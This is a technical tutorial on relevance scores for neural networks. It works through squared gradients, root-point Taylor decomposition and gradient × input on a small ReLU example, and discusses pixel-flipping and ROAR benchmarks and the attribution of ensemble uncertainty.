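# Taylor-Expansion and Layer-Wise Relevance Scores for Neural Networks, and Their Extension to Uncertainty

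## What a relevance score is, and the mathematics it needs

A relevance score is a number that measures how much one feature of an input contributed to a neural network's output. The feature can be a pixel, a word or a column in a table. Researchers compute relevance scores after training, for one input at a time, and often display them as a heatmap, with colours laid over the input. If a network classifies a photograph as "boat", the strong colours in a good heatmap lie on the pixels that led to that classification.

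This activity is called feature attribution, and it is one branch of explainable AI. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, distinguish it from explanation and from causal effects. Explanation is broader and also includes, for instance, pointing to similar examples or writing down a rule. A causal effect is the change in the prediction after someone intervenes on a feature, and attribution methods measure it only under extra assumptions about how the data arose.

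*Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) gives an example of why relevance scores are useful. Two image classifiers were about equally accurate at recognising horses. Heatmaps showed that one, a deep neural network, relied on the outline of the horse, while the other, an older type of model, relied mostly on a copyright tag that appeared on many of the horse photographs. The older model's accuracy would drop sharply on photographs without the tag, which the ordinary test score did not reveal.

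### Splitting an output among features

The network is a function $f$ that maps an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ to a single number. For a classifier with many classes, $f$ is the score of the class under study. Attributing $f(x)$ means assigning a number $R_i$ to each feature $x_i$. A positive $R_i$ counts as evidence for the class and a negative $R_i$ as evidence against it. This convention goes back to *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015).

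Anyone can read $x$ and $f(x)$ off the network, but the contributions depend on what the input is compared with. Sarpong and Commey give the example of $f = x_1 x_2$ at $(1, 1)$, where the output is 1. They apply integrated gradients, a common method that adds up slopes along the straight path from a reference input to the actual one. If the reference is $(0, 0)$, each feature gets ½. If it is $(1, 0)$, $x_2$ gets 1 and $x_1$ gets 0, because only $x_2$ differs from the reference. Neither answer is wrong. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

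### Three questions

Some of this disagreement arises because people use the word "relevant" for different things. Suppose a model prices a house at 2,000 per square metre of floor, plus 30,000 per garage, minus 1,000 per year of age. For a 40-year-old house with 100 square metres of floor and no garage, the model's price is 160,000.

*What makes the output this large?* The floor area does. The garage term contributes nothing, because there is no garage.

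*What would change the output?* Here the garage comes out on top. Adding one raises the price by 30,000, far more than one extra square metre or one year less. (This ranking depends on the units, of course. Measure the floor in hundreds of square metres and it wins.)

*What makes the prediction uncertain?* Suppose several models, trained on different samples of sales, agree on the value of floors and garages but deduct between 500 and 1,500 per year of age. Their prices for this house then range from 140,000 to 180,000, and the whole spread comes from the deduction for age.

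Using an image classifier as an example, Montavon and colleagues distinguish the question "what makes this image a car?", which concerns the size of the model's output, from "what makes this image more/less a car?", which concerns a change in it. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) makes a similar distinction between global attribution, which describes a feature's effect relative to a baseline, and local attribution, which describes the response to infinitesimally small changes. Despite the names, both kinds concern a single input. Explaining a model's uncertainty has had much less attention, according to Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2024). Their paper, *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects*, presents a form of uncertainty attribution, which divides a model's predictive uncertainty among the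 input features.

### A network small enough to solve by hand

A neuron in a typical network takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a simple nonlinear function. The most common choice is the rectified linear unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, which passes positive numbers through unchanged and replaces negative ones by zero. A neuron with positive output is active. The running example has two inputs, two such neurons and an output that adds them up:

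$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + 2x_2 - 1), \qquad f = h_1 + h_2.$$

The input to explain is $x = (3, 2)$. At this input, $h_1 = 3 - 2 = 1$ and $h_2 = 3 + 4 - 1 = 6$, so $f(x) = 7$.

The gradient of $f$ is the list of its partial derivatives, $\nabla f = (\partial f/\partial x_1, \partial f/\partial x_2)$. Each entry is the rate at which the output changes when one feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Both neurons are active at $(3, 2)$, so $h_1$ contributes $(1, -1)$ and $h_2$ contributes $(1, 2)$, which add up to a gradient of $(2, 1)$. Raising $x_1$ by 0.1 lifts the output to 7.2, and raising $x_2$ by 0.1 lifts it to 7.1. The 1 for $x_2$ is the net result of two opposing effects, since a larger $x_2$ lowers $h_1$ and raises $h_2$. For networks of realistic size, backpropagation (the same backward pass that training uses) computes the whole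 gradient at once, which is a large part of why relevance scores are so often built from gradients.

The gradient $(2, 1)$ does not hold everywhere. The lines $x_1 = x_2$ and $x_1 + 2x_2 = 1$, where the neurons switch on or off, cut the plane into four pieces:

| Where | Active neurons | $f$ | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 > x_2$ and $x_1 + 2x_2 > 1$ | both | $2x_1 + x_2 - 1$ | $(2, 1)$ |
| $x_1 > x_2$ and $x_1 + 2x_2 < 1$ | $h_1$ only | $x_1 - x_2$ | $(1, -1)$ |
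| $x_1 < x_2$ and $x_1 + 2x_2 > 1$ | $h_2$ only | $x_1 + 2x_2 - 1$ | $(1, 2)$ |
| $x_1 < x_2$ and $x_1 + 2x_2 < 1$ | none | $0$ | $(0, 0)$ |

Each piece is a linear region, a connected set of inputs over which a ReLU network has one constant gradient. The input $(3, 2)$ lies in the region where both neurons are active. At the boundary between two regions, the output changes continuously but the gradient jumps. A small step across the nearby line $x_1 = x_2$ changes the gradient from $(2, 1)$ to $(1, 2)$, so any score built directly on the gradient can jump too.

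Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, found six commonly used definitions of "linear region" that are not equivalent. Some depend on which neurons are active, others only on the function that the network computes. All six give four regions for the running example, but the counts can differ in larger networks. Stargalla and colleagues also proved that, under every definition, no algorithm can count the regions in polynomial time, even with one hidden layer, unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false.

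### Taylor expansion

The first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function by a flat plane that touches it at a chosen reference point $\tilde{x}$:

$$f(x) = f(\tilde{x}) + \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\Big|_{\tilde{x}} (x_i - \tilde{x}_i) + \varepsilon.$$

The remainder $\varepsilon$ is the difference between $f(x)$ and the plane's value at $x$. The sum in the middle has one term per feature, so each term is a candidate for that feature's relevance score. If the reference is a root point, meaning that $f(\tilde{x}) = 0$, and the remainder is also zero, the terms add up to $f(x)$ exactly.

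For a smooth function, the remainder comes from curvature. A ReLU network has no curvature inside a linear region, so the remainder is zero when $x$ and $\tilde{x}$ lie in the same region, and any error comes from kinks between the two points. With $(3, 2)$ as the reference, the expansion predicts $7 + 2 \cdot 0.5 = 8$ at $(3.5, 2)$, which is correct because both points are in the same region. At $(1, 2)$ it predicts $7 - 2 \cdot 2 = 3$, but the network outputs 4. The expansion extends $h_1$ linearly to $-1$, while the ReLU sets it to 0, which accounts for the remainder of 1.

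A good reference must give a zero output and lie in the same linear region as the input, but these requirements can conflict. Montavon and colleagues point out that ReLU networks without biases avoid this conflict. Their output scales with the input, $f(tx) = t f(x)$ for $t \ge 0$, so shrinking $x$ towards the origin brings the output towards zero without leaving the region. The running example has a bias of $-1$ in $h_2$ and does not scale this way. Doubling the input to $(6, 4)$ gives an output of 15, not 14.

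### Conservation

Conservation is the requirement that the relevance scores add up to the output being explained:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} R_i = f(x).$$

Conservation would require the two scores in the running example to sum to 7. This requirement applies when the question is what makes the output this large, and it lets a reader treat scores as shares of a total. Pixel scores can then be summed over a region of the image to give that region's share. Completeness, a closely related requirement, is that the scores sum to $f(x) - f(\tilde{x})$, the difference from a reference output. It coincides with conservation when the reference is a root point.

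Conservation alone constrains the scores very little. The pairs $(7, 0)$, $(3.5, 3.5)$ and $(100, -93)$ all satisfy it, and Bach and colleagues warned that it doesn't guarantee a unique or meaningful answer. Every method that satisfies conservation therefore needs another principle for choosing among the possible scores.

Biases cause a more specific problem. Around $(3, 2)$ the network computes $2x_1 + x_2 - 1$, and the $-1$ belongs to neither feature, but a method that conserves the output must still assign it to some feature. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) shows that no set of $D$ scores can satisfy both completeness and even a weak form of local attribution, because a linear model of $D$ features has $D + 1$ parameters, which $D$ scores cannot summarise. In the running example, the gradient stays at $(2, 1)$ throughout the region around $(3, 2)$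 while the output varies, so scores that mirror the gradient cannot keep adding up to the output. This is a strong reason to keep the question about size separate from the question about change, since no single set of scores can answer both.

### Testing scores by feature flipping

The usual experimental test of relevance scores is feature flipping, called pixel flipping for images. The tester removes the feature with the highest score, records the network's output, and repeats with the next feature until none remain. A steep early fall in the output, and so a small area under its curve, suggests that the network depends on the highest-scoring features. However, a network generally cannot run with a gap in its input, so the tester must replace each removed feature with some other value, such as black, an average colour or the output of an image generator.

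The choice of replacement can decide which method ranks best. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, ranked three methods by removing the most influential features first. Integrated gradients came first when the replacements came from random training images, and last when a diffusion model generated them. The output may also fall because the altered image is unlike anything in the training data, whether or not the missing pixels mattered. A flipping result with one kind of replacement is therefore weak evidence that one method beats another. *MambaLIFT* (2026) reports its main pixel-flipping test with an average colour as the replacement, then repeats it with a blur.

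### Uncertainty

To ask why a model is unsure, one first needs a number for how unsure it is. A common choice is ensemble variance. Train $M$ networks separately, give them all the same input, and compute the variance of their predictions $y_1, \dots, y_M$ around the average $\bar{y}$:

$$s^2 = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} (y_m - \bar{y})^2.$$

For three networks that predict 6, 7 and 8, $s^2 = 2/3$, and for three that all predict 7, $s^2 = 0$. The same formula applies to Monte Carlo dropout, which gets varied predictions from a single network by switching off random neurons. Textbooks distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance in the data, as with the next toss of a fair coin, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the model's lack of knowledge. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that in an ensemble of classifiers, people often treat each member's own uncertainty as an estimate of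 the aleatoric type and the disagreement between members as an estimate of the epistemic type.

Both the division and that reading are open to question. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that researchers use each of the two words for several distinct quantities. In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) gives a counterexample to the standard definition of epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove. Suppose inputs come in two kinds, A and B, and the training data contain only A, where the labels are coin flips. Every B has the same label, which is fixed by a hidden bit. A model asked about B is uncertain because it doesn't know that bit. No amount of further A data reduces this uncertainty, but a single labelled B would remove it.

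Young also proved that ensemble disagreement can fail to measure epistemic uncertainty at all. In one training regime, the disagreement shrinks to zero while the epistemic uncertainty stays positive. In another, where the networks fit their training data exactly, the disagreement equals leftover noise from the random starting weights, at a scale that depends on a training setting. It is therefore safest to read an attribution of $s^2$ as showing only which features make these particular networks disagree.

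## Squared gradients as relevance scores

The simplest relevance score built from a derivative is the squared gradient:

$$R_i = \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right)^2.$$

In the running example the gradient at $(3, 2)$ is $(2, 1)$, so the scores are $(4, 1)$. Many papers call this method sensitivity analysis, a name also used for other techniques.

Montavon and colleagues point out that the scores add up to the squared length of the gradient,

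$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} R_i = \|\nabla f(x)\|^2,$$

so they divide up the function's local variation and leave its value unexplained. In the running example the sum is 5, while the output is 7. If the input moves to $(30, 20)$, the output rises to 79 but the scores stay at $(4, 1)$, because both points lie in the same linear region. Squared gradients therefore violate conservation, although they are proportional to the terms of a Taylor decomposition when the nearest root point lies in the input's own linear region, as the next section explains.

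### What the formula leaves out

Squaring the gradient discards its sign, so a heatmap of squared gradients cannot separate evidence for a class from evidence against it. At $(2, -1)$, for example, only $h_1$ is active, the gradient is $(1, -1)$ and the scores are $(1, 1)$. Raising $x_1$ raises the output and raising $x_2$ lowers it, but the two features get the same score.

The formula also leaves out the feature's value. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with a linear classifier, $f(x) = \sum_i x_i w_i$. A natural way to divide its output is $R_i = x_i w_i$, which is zero when the feature is absent. The squared gradient is $w_i^2$ whether or not the feature is present. The house in the previous section has no garage, but the garage still gets a score of $30{,}000^2$, more than 99%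 of the total.

Similarly, when Samek and colleagues explained a photograph classified as "scooter", the empty street got large scores. They interpret this to mean that drawing motorbike-like shapes there would raise the class score. In *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) trained a small network to detect a handwritten digit from 0 to 3 next to a distracting digit from 4 to 9. Most of the squared-gradient relevance fell on the digit it was meant to detect, but a considerable amount fell on the empty border of the image. The scores in these empty areas may correctly show where a change would alter the output, but they are misleading as an explanation of why the output is large.

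Squaring also makes the scores more sensitive to units. A change of unit that multiplies a feature's slope by 100 multiplies its score by 10,000. Pixels mostly share one unit, so this matters mainly for tables whose features have different units.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, scored each pixel by the absolute gradient $|\partial f/\partial x_i|$ instead of the squared gradient and, for colour images, kept the largest of the three channel values. They reasoned that the size of a weight in a linear model shows how important its pixel is, and that a first-order Taylor expansion approximates any network as linear around one image. They used the resulting maps to draw boxes around objects, with a network trained only on image labels. The correct box was missing from the top five guesses for 46.4% of test images, compared with 29.9% for the winner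 of that year's competition, which was trained on boxes.

For a grey-scale image, squares and absolute values rank the pixels identically but give them different shares of the total. In the running example, the absolute values are $(2, 1)$, which gives $x_1$ two thirds of the total, while squaring gives it four fifths. In colour, the ranking can also change. A pixel with channel slopes $(3, 0, 0)$ ranks above one with $(2, 2, 2)$ if the score is the largest absolute value, but below it if the score is the sum of squares (9 against 12).

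### The question that squared gradients answer

There is a question to which the squares are the right answer. Suppose each feature carries a small random error $\epsilon_i$ with mean zero and variance $\sigma_i^2$, and the errors are independent. To first order,

$$f(x + \epsilon) \approx f(x) + \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\, \epsilon_i.$$

The first term is constant and contributes no variance. The variance of a sum of independent terms is the sum of their variances, and multiplying a random quantity by a constant multiplies its variance by the constant squared. Hence

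$$\mathrm{Var}\big[f(x + \epsilon)\big] \approx \sum_{i=1}^{d} \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right)^2 \sigma_i^2.$$

Each term is one feature's contribution to the output variance. If all features were equally noisy, these contributions would be proportional to the squared gradients, so $R_i$ measures how much of the output noise would then come from feature $i$. For the running example with a standard deviation of 0.1 on both inputs, the output variance is $0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05$, and $x_1$ accounts for 80% of it.

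Including the noise explicitly also removes the problem with units. Suppose a surveyor measures the floor area with a standard deviation of 2 square metres, the age with a standard deviation of 5 years, and the number of garages exactly. The floor area contributes $(2{,}000 \cdot 2)^2 = 16$ million to the variance of the price, the age contributes $(1{,}000 \cdot 5)^2 = 25$ million, and the number of garages contributes nothing. The price then has a standard deviation of about 6,400, and 61% of its variance comes from the age. These shares don't depend on the units, because changing an input's units changes its slope and its noise by factors that cancel.

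The derivation assumes that the noise is independent across inputs. If one disturbance shifts both inputs of the running example by the same amount, with variance $\sigma^2$, the output variance is $(2 + 1)^2\sigma^2 = 9\sigma^2$. If it shifts them by equal amounts in opposite directions, the variance is $(2 - 1)^2\sigma^2 = \sigma^2$. The formula gives $5\sigma^2$ in both cases because squaring discards the gradients' signs, which matter when errors are correlated. Errors in photographs often are, since a change in lighting affects neighbouring pixels together.

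The noise must also be small enough that most noisy inputs stay within one linear region. In the running example, almost none leave the region at a standard deviation of 0.1, but about 24% cross the line $x_1 = x_2$, where the gradient changes, at a standard deviation of 1. The opposite problem is saturation, where the slope has flattened out at the input even though the feature matters further away. A later section covers saturation.

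If every feature can change by at most $\delta$ within the linear region, the largest possible change in the output is $\delta \sum_i |\partial f/\partial x_i|$. Absolute gradients therefore divide this worst-case change among the features, while squared gradients divide the output variance caused by random noise. Neither derivation requires $f$ to be a class score, and the section on CovLRP examines the case where $f$ is the ensemble variance $s^2$.

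### From one input to a whole dataset

Ecologists summed squared derivatives over whole datasets years before heatmaps of image classifiers became common. They called the method PaD, for "partial derivatives". *Review and comparison of methods to study the contribution of variables* (Gevrey, Dimopoulos and Lek, 2003) compared it with six alternatives. The score of feature $i$ is the squared derivative of the output with respect to that feature, summed over all $N$ samples and usually given as a percentage of the total for all features. It describes the model's behaviour over the dataset rather than a single prediction.

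*Assessing the Contribution of the Environmental Parameters to Eutrophication* (Hadjisolomou, Stefanidis and colleagues, 2016) applied PaD to a network that predicted chlorophyll, a proxy for algae, in Lake Pamvotis, Greece. The study used seven inputs and 161 samples. Water temperature received 50% of the total score and dissolved phosphorus 17%, while dissolved nitrogen ranked last. Yet every version of the network without nitrogen as an input performed worse, so nitrogen's low score did not mean the network could do without it.

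*Orthodontic Treatment Planning based on Artificial Neural Networks* applies the same sum to 24 features of 302 patients. *NNVA* (2019) replaces a yeast-cell simulation with a neural network and uses squared derivatives to assess the simulation's 35 input parameters. *NeuralSens* (2020), an R package, reports the mean and standard deviation of the derivatives alongside the mean of their squares. The extra figures help because an average can hide a feature that matters a lot for a few inputs and hardly at all for the rest. *Metric Tools for Sensitivity Analysis with Applications to Neural Networks* (2023) addresses this problem with curves that show how the derivatives are distributed.

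Global sensitivity analysis, a branch of statistics, gives the average a more precise meaning. It studies how much of the output's variance each feature accounts for when all features range over their full distributions. The total Sobol index $S_i^{\mathrm{tot}}$ is the share of that variance which involves feature $i$, either alone or in combination with others. Ilya Sobol and Sergei Kucherenko proved in 2009 that, for independent features spread uniformly between 0 and 1,

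$$S_i^{\mathrm{tot}} \le \frac{\nu_i}{\pi^2 D}, \qquad \nu_i = \int \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right)^2 dx,$$

where $D$ is the variance of the output. The average squared gradient $\nu_i$ thus sets an upper limit on a feature's importance. A small value is a good reason to drop the feature from a model.

A large value is weaker evidence, as the running example shows. Let both inputs range over the unit square. Weighting the squared gradients by the area of each linear region gives $\nu_1 = 23/12 \approx 1.92$ and $\nu_2 = 26/12 \approx 2.17$. The output variance is $D = 37/144 \approx 0.257$, so the bound limits $x_1$ to 76% of the variance and $x_2$ to 85%. The exact indices are 54% and 48%, so the bounds hold but rank the two features in the wrong order. The exact indices sum to more than 100% because each includes the interaction.

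### Averaging over noisy copies

Gradients can also be averaged around a single input. Heatmaps of raw gradients tend to look speckled. To reduce this, Smilkov and colleagues proposed *SmoothGrad* (2017), which adds random noise to each of $n$ copies of the image and averages the copies' gradients. The noise is usually Gaussian, and *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021) gives its typical standard deviation as 10–20% of the difference between the largest and smallest pixel values.

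Two variants treat the same noisy gradients differently. SmoothGrad-Squared squares each one before averaging, and VarGrad takes their variance. For any feature,

$$\text{mean of squares} = (\text{mean})^2 + \text{variance},$$

so SmoothGrad-Squared equals the square of SmoothGrad plus VarGrad.

The difference appears wherever gradients change sign. The point $(3, -1)$ in the running example lies on the line where $h_2$ switches on. With a little noise, half the copies have the gradient $(2, 1)$ and half have $(1, -1)$. SmoothGrad gives $(1.5, 0)$, so $x_2$ appears irrelevant, although any small change in $x_2$ alters the output in proportion. SmoothGrad-Squared gives $(2.5, 1)$ and VarGrad gives $(0.25, 1)$. SmoothGrad-Squared also bounds the effect of noise on the output. For independent Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, $\sigma^2$ times a feature's average squared gradient is an upper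 bound on the part of the output variance that involves the feature, even when the noise moves the input across many regions.

### Removing pixels and retraining

The largest test of whether squaring helps in practice comes from Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their test, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), avoids pixel flipping's problem with unfamiliar images by training new networks on the altered ones:

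1. Train a network and compute a relevance score for every pixel of every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-scoring 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered training images and measure their accuracy on the altered test images.

Lower accuracy counts in the method's favour, since it suggests that the removed pixels held the useful information. Hooker and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, five times for each setting on three datasets. As controls, they removed pixels chosen at random or by an edge detector, which does not use the network.

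Without retraining, a network's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.68% to 0.5% when 90% of pixels were removed at random, while a network retrained on such images reached 63.53%. In a toy problem with 4 informative features out of 16, even the worst possible ranking seemed to work without retraining, but with retraining the accuracy held until informative features were removed.

The accuracies after removing 90% of pixels were as follows for Food-101 (photographs of dishes) and Birdsnap (photographs of birds):

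| Pixels removed by | Food-101 (%) | Birdsnap (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 84.54 | 66.65 |
| Random choice | 68.37 | 38.12 |
| Gradient | 78.36 | 56.08 |
| SmoothGrad | 83.14 | 65.02 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 8.34 | 12.40 |
| VarGrad | 15.69 | 9.23 |

The plain gradient did worse than chance, and averaging gradients, as SmoothGrad does, was even worse. On Food-101, removing the nine tenths of each image that SmoothGrad scored highest lowered the retrained network's accuracy by less than two percentage points. Averaging the squared gradients instead, as SmoothGrad-Squared does, lowered accuracy to 8.34%. On ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared similarly lowered it to 11.09%.

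The gradient's sign explains part of this. An unsquared ranking removes pixels with positive gradients first and the most negative ones last, though those may be just as informative. When Hooker and colleagues squared a single gradient without averaging, the resulting ranking did slightly better than random removal. This supports ignoring the sign when looking for informative pixels, but it leaves most of the gap unexplained. Hooker and colleagues offered no full explanation, but they noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tended to remove whole objects, while other methods removed pixels scattered across the image.

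That observation matters because ROAR gives better scores to methods that remove compact regions, however the location is chosen. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two ways of removing pixels without using information from any network. On a dataset of bird photographs, accuracy after retraining was 61.95% when 90% of pixels were removed at scattered random positions, but 5.33% when one random rectangle of the same area was removed. Neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so a retrained network can compensate for scattered gaps far more easily than for a missing block.

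Song and colleagues then blurred the relevance maps of several methods, most of them in squared form. Blurring uses neither the image nor the network, so it cannot add information about how the network works. But it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons. It also improved the result in 78 of 81 comparisons in ROAD, a later variant of the test meant to reduce such confounding. Before blurring, the smoothness of a method's maps accounted for 82–95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy between methods, depending on the dataset and the share of pixels removed.

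They also constructed a case in which ROAR fails completely. The input is two independent coin flips, and the label is the first flip. A relevance map that always marks the first flip, regardless of which flip the network uses, gets the best possible ROAR score even though it contains no information about the network.

Many of the improvements from blurring were small, so blur alone probably doesn't explain a drop from 83% to 8%. SmoothGrad-Squared is clearly good at finding pixels whose removal makes the images hard to classify. But ROAR retrains the network, so it measures how much a new network can learn from the remaining pixels. Its figures are therefore weak evidence about whether the original network relied on the removed pixels.

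## First-order Taylor decomposition around a root point

A Taylor decomposition explains the size of an output by comparing the input with another input for which the output is zero. Bach and colleagues proposed it in the same paper as layer-wise relevance propagation, which the next section covers. The relevance scores are the first-order terms of the expansion at such a root point $\tilde{x}$:

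$$R_i = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\Big|_{\tilde{x}} (x_i - \tilde{x}_i).$$

A feature gets a large score if its value differs from the root's and the output responds to it there.

Bach and colleagues had in mind classifiers whose output is positive when the class is present and negative when it is absent. The roots then form the decision boundary, where the classifier is most uncertain, and the scores explain what puts $x$ on its side of the boundary.

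Earlier heatmap methods in effect expanded at $x$ itself. Bach and colleagues object that the gradient at $x$ has no direct relationship to the value $f(x)$. The gradient also may not point to a nearby root, because following it downhill can end at a local minimum where the output is still positive. They want the root close to $x$ because a first-order expansion is more accurate over short distances.

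### Three roots for the running example

The running example's output $f$ is never negative, so using it as a classifier requires a threshold. Suppose the classifier accepts an input when $f$ exceeds 3. The quantity to explain is $g = f - 3$, which equals 4 at $(3, 2)$. Where both neurons are active, $g = 2x_1 + x_2 - 4$, so every point on the line $2x_1 + x_2 = 4$ inside that region is a root.

Bach and colleagues suggest finding roots in practice with a line search between $x$ and an input $x'$ that the classifier puts on the other side of the boundary. The output changes sign somewhere on the segment between them, so repeatedly halving the segment locates a root. In the running example, $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ both have $g = -2$ and can serve as $x'$. The table compares the resulting roots with the nearest root.

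| How the root was found | Root | Gradient there | Scores | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest to $(3, 2)$ | $(1.4, 1.2)$ | $(2, 1)$ | $(3.2, 0.8)$ | 4 |
| Line search towards $(1, 0)$ | $(1.67, 0.67)$ | $(2, 1)$ | $(2.67, 1.33)$ | 4 |
| Line search towards $(0, 1)$ | $(1.2, 1.4)$ | $(1, 2)$ | $(1.8, 1.2)$ | 3 |

The search towards $(0, 1)$ crosses the line $x_1 = x_2$, where $h_1$ switches off, leaving a remainder of 1. The root it finds is only 0.28 from the nearest root, but $x_1$'s share of the total falls from 80% to 60%. Bach and colleagues recommend keeping the root with the smallest remainder, or averaging over several good ones. Choosing the smallest remainder doesn't identify a single root here, because the other two roots both have a remainder of zero but give different scores.

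### The nearest root gives rescaled squared gradients

Montavon and colleagues, in their 2015 paper, define the nearest root as the solution of a minimisation problem:

$$\min_{\xi} \|\xi - x\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(\xi) = 0 \ \text{ and } \ \xi \in \mathcal{X},$$

where $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of permitted inputs. If the solution lies in the same linear region as $x$, and the limits of $\mathcal{X}$ don't interfere, it has a simple formula. Within the region,

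$$g(\xi) = g(x) + \nabla g \cdot (\xi - x),$$

so the roots form a plane perpendicular to the gradient. The shortest route to a plane is perpendicular to it, which means that $\tilde{x} = x - t\,\nabla g$ for some number $t$. Substituting this into the equation gives $g(x) - t\,\|\nabla g\|^2 = 0$, so $t = g(x)/\|\nabla g\|^2$. The scores are therefore

$$R_i = \frac{\partial g}{\partial x_i} \cdot t\,\frac{\partial g}{\partial x_i} = g(x)\,\frac{(\partial g/\partial x_i)^2}{\|\nabla g\|^2}.$$

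These are the squared gradients, rescaled to add up to $g(x)$. In the running example they are $4 \cdot (4, 1)/5 = (3.2, 0.8)$. *DeepFool* (2015), a method for finding the smallest change that makes a classifier err, uses the same projection.

This result agrees with Montavon and colleagues' account of sensitivity analysis. They describe squared gradients as a Taylor expansion at a point $\xi = x - \delta\,\nabla f$, a tiny step downhill from $x$. With $\delta = 0.01$, the running example has $g(\xi) = 3.95$ and scores of $(0.04, 0.01)$, so almost all of the output stays in the zero-order term, which is not attributed to any feature. Increasing $\delta$ to $0.8$ reaches the nearest root, where the zero-order term is zero and the scores are $(3.2, 0.8)$, still in a ratio of 4 to 1.

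Within one linear region, therefore, the gradient at $x$ points to the nearest root, and it might mislead only when there is a kink between $x$ and that root. Nearest-root scores also share the weaknesses of squared gradients. They all have the sign of $g(x)$, so they cannot make the distinction Bach and colleagues wanted between evidence for and against a class. Montavon and colleagues nevertheless count the shared sign as an advantage for a function that measures how much of an object is present.

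The scores also ignore whether a feature is present. Suppose we want to explain why the house from the first section, which has no garage and is priced at 160,000, costs more than 100,000. The nearest root has about minus two garages, so the number of garages gets 99% of the 60,000 difference. The condition $\xi \in \mathcal{X}$ prevents this. If the number of garages can't be negative, the nearest root has 76 square metres of floor, is 52 years old and has no garage. The floor area then gets 48,000, the age 12,000 (because the house is younger than the root) and the number of garages nothing.

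Which root is nearest also depends on the units of the inputs. If $x_1$ in the running example is recorded in half-units, so that its value is 6 instead of 3, the nearest root becomes $(2, 0)$ in the old units and the scores change to $(2, 2)$.

### Gradient × input, and what biases do to it

A ReLU network without biases has a root that requires no search. Its output scales with the input, as the first section explained, so the reference can be $\varepsilon x$ for a tiny positive $\varepsilon$. Montavon and colleagues show in their 2017 tutorial that, as $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero, the Taylor scores approach

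$$R_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i},$$

with the gradient taken at $x$. This score is called gradient × input. Differentiating $f(tx) = t f(x)$ with respect to $t$ at $t = 1$ gives $\sum_i x_i\, \partial f/\partial x_i = f(x)$, so the scores satisfy conservation exactly. In these networks, then, the gradient at $x$ does have a direct relationship to the value $f(x)$.

In the running example, gradient × input gives $(3 \cdot 2,\ 2 \cdot 1) = (6, 2)$. The scores sum to 8, but the output is 7. The bias of $-1$ in $h_2$ lowers the output from 8 to 7 without changing the gradient at $(3, 2)$, so it doesn't affect the scores.

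The missing amount has an exact formula. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* treats each bias $b_k$ as one more input and obtains

$$f(x) = \sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} + \sum_k b_k\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial b_k},$$

which is $8 - 1 = 7$ here. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) checked the identity numerically and found it accurate to rounding error. The bias term is constant within a linear region, as *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) notes, and it jumps at the boundaries. In the running example it is $-1$ wherever $h_2$ is active and 0 elsewhere.

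The bias term can be substantial in real networks. Some biases are explicit parameters, while others are implicit, such as the running averages in batch normalisation, a common layer that standardises activations. *Full-Gradient Representation* reports that the implicit biases are often much larger than the explicit ones. The split can also be made partway through a network. For VGG-16, a standard image classifier, *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (2020) divides a score of 23.7 for the class "gazelle" between the activations of layer 6 and the biases of layers 7 to 16.

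One remedy is to remove the biases from every layer. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021) did this in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* and called the effect on accuracy "surprisingly minor" in two application areas. Gradient × input then equals integrated gradients from an all-zero reference, so one gradient computation replaces the usual 20 to 300.

Removing the biases restores conservation, but the scores still compare the input with zero, which is useful only if zero is a meaningful reference. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) points out that zero is the mean state in normalised data, so a variable close to its average gets a score close to zero. In images, what zero represents depends on how the pixels are coded. Montavon and colleagues coded black as $-0.5$ in their digit experiment, so an empty background pixel could get a non-zero score from gradient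 × input. If black is coded as zero, every black pixel scores zero, even in the gap that distinguishes a 3 from an 8.

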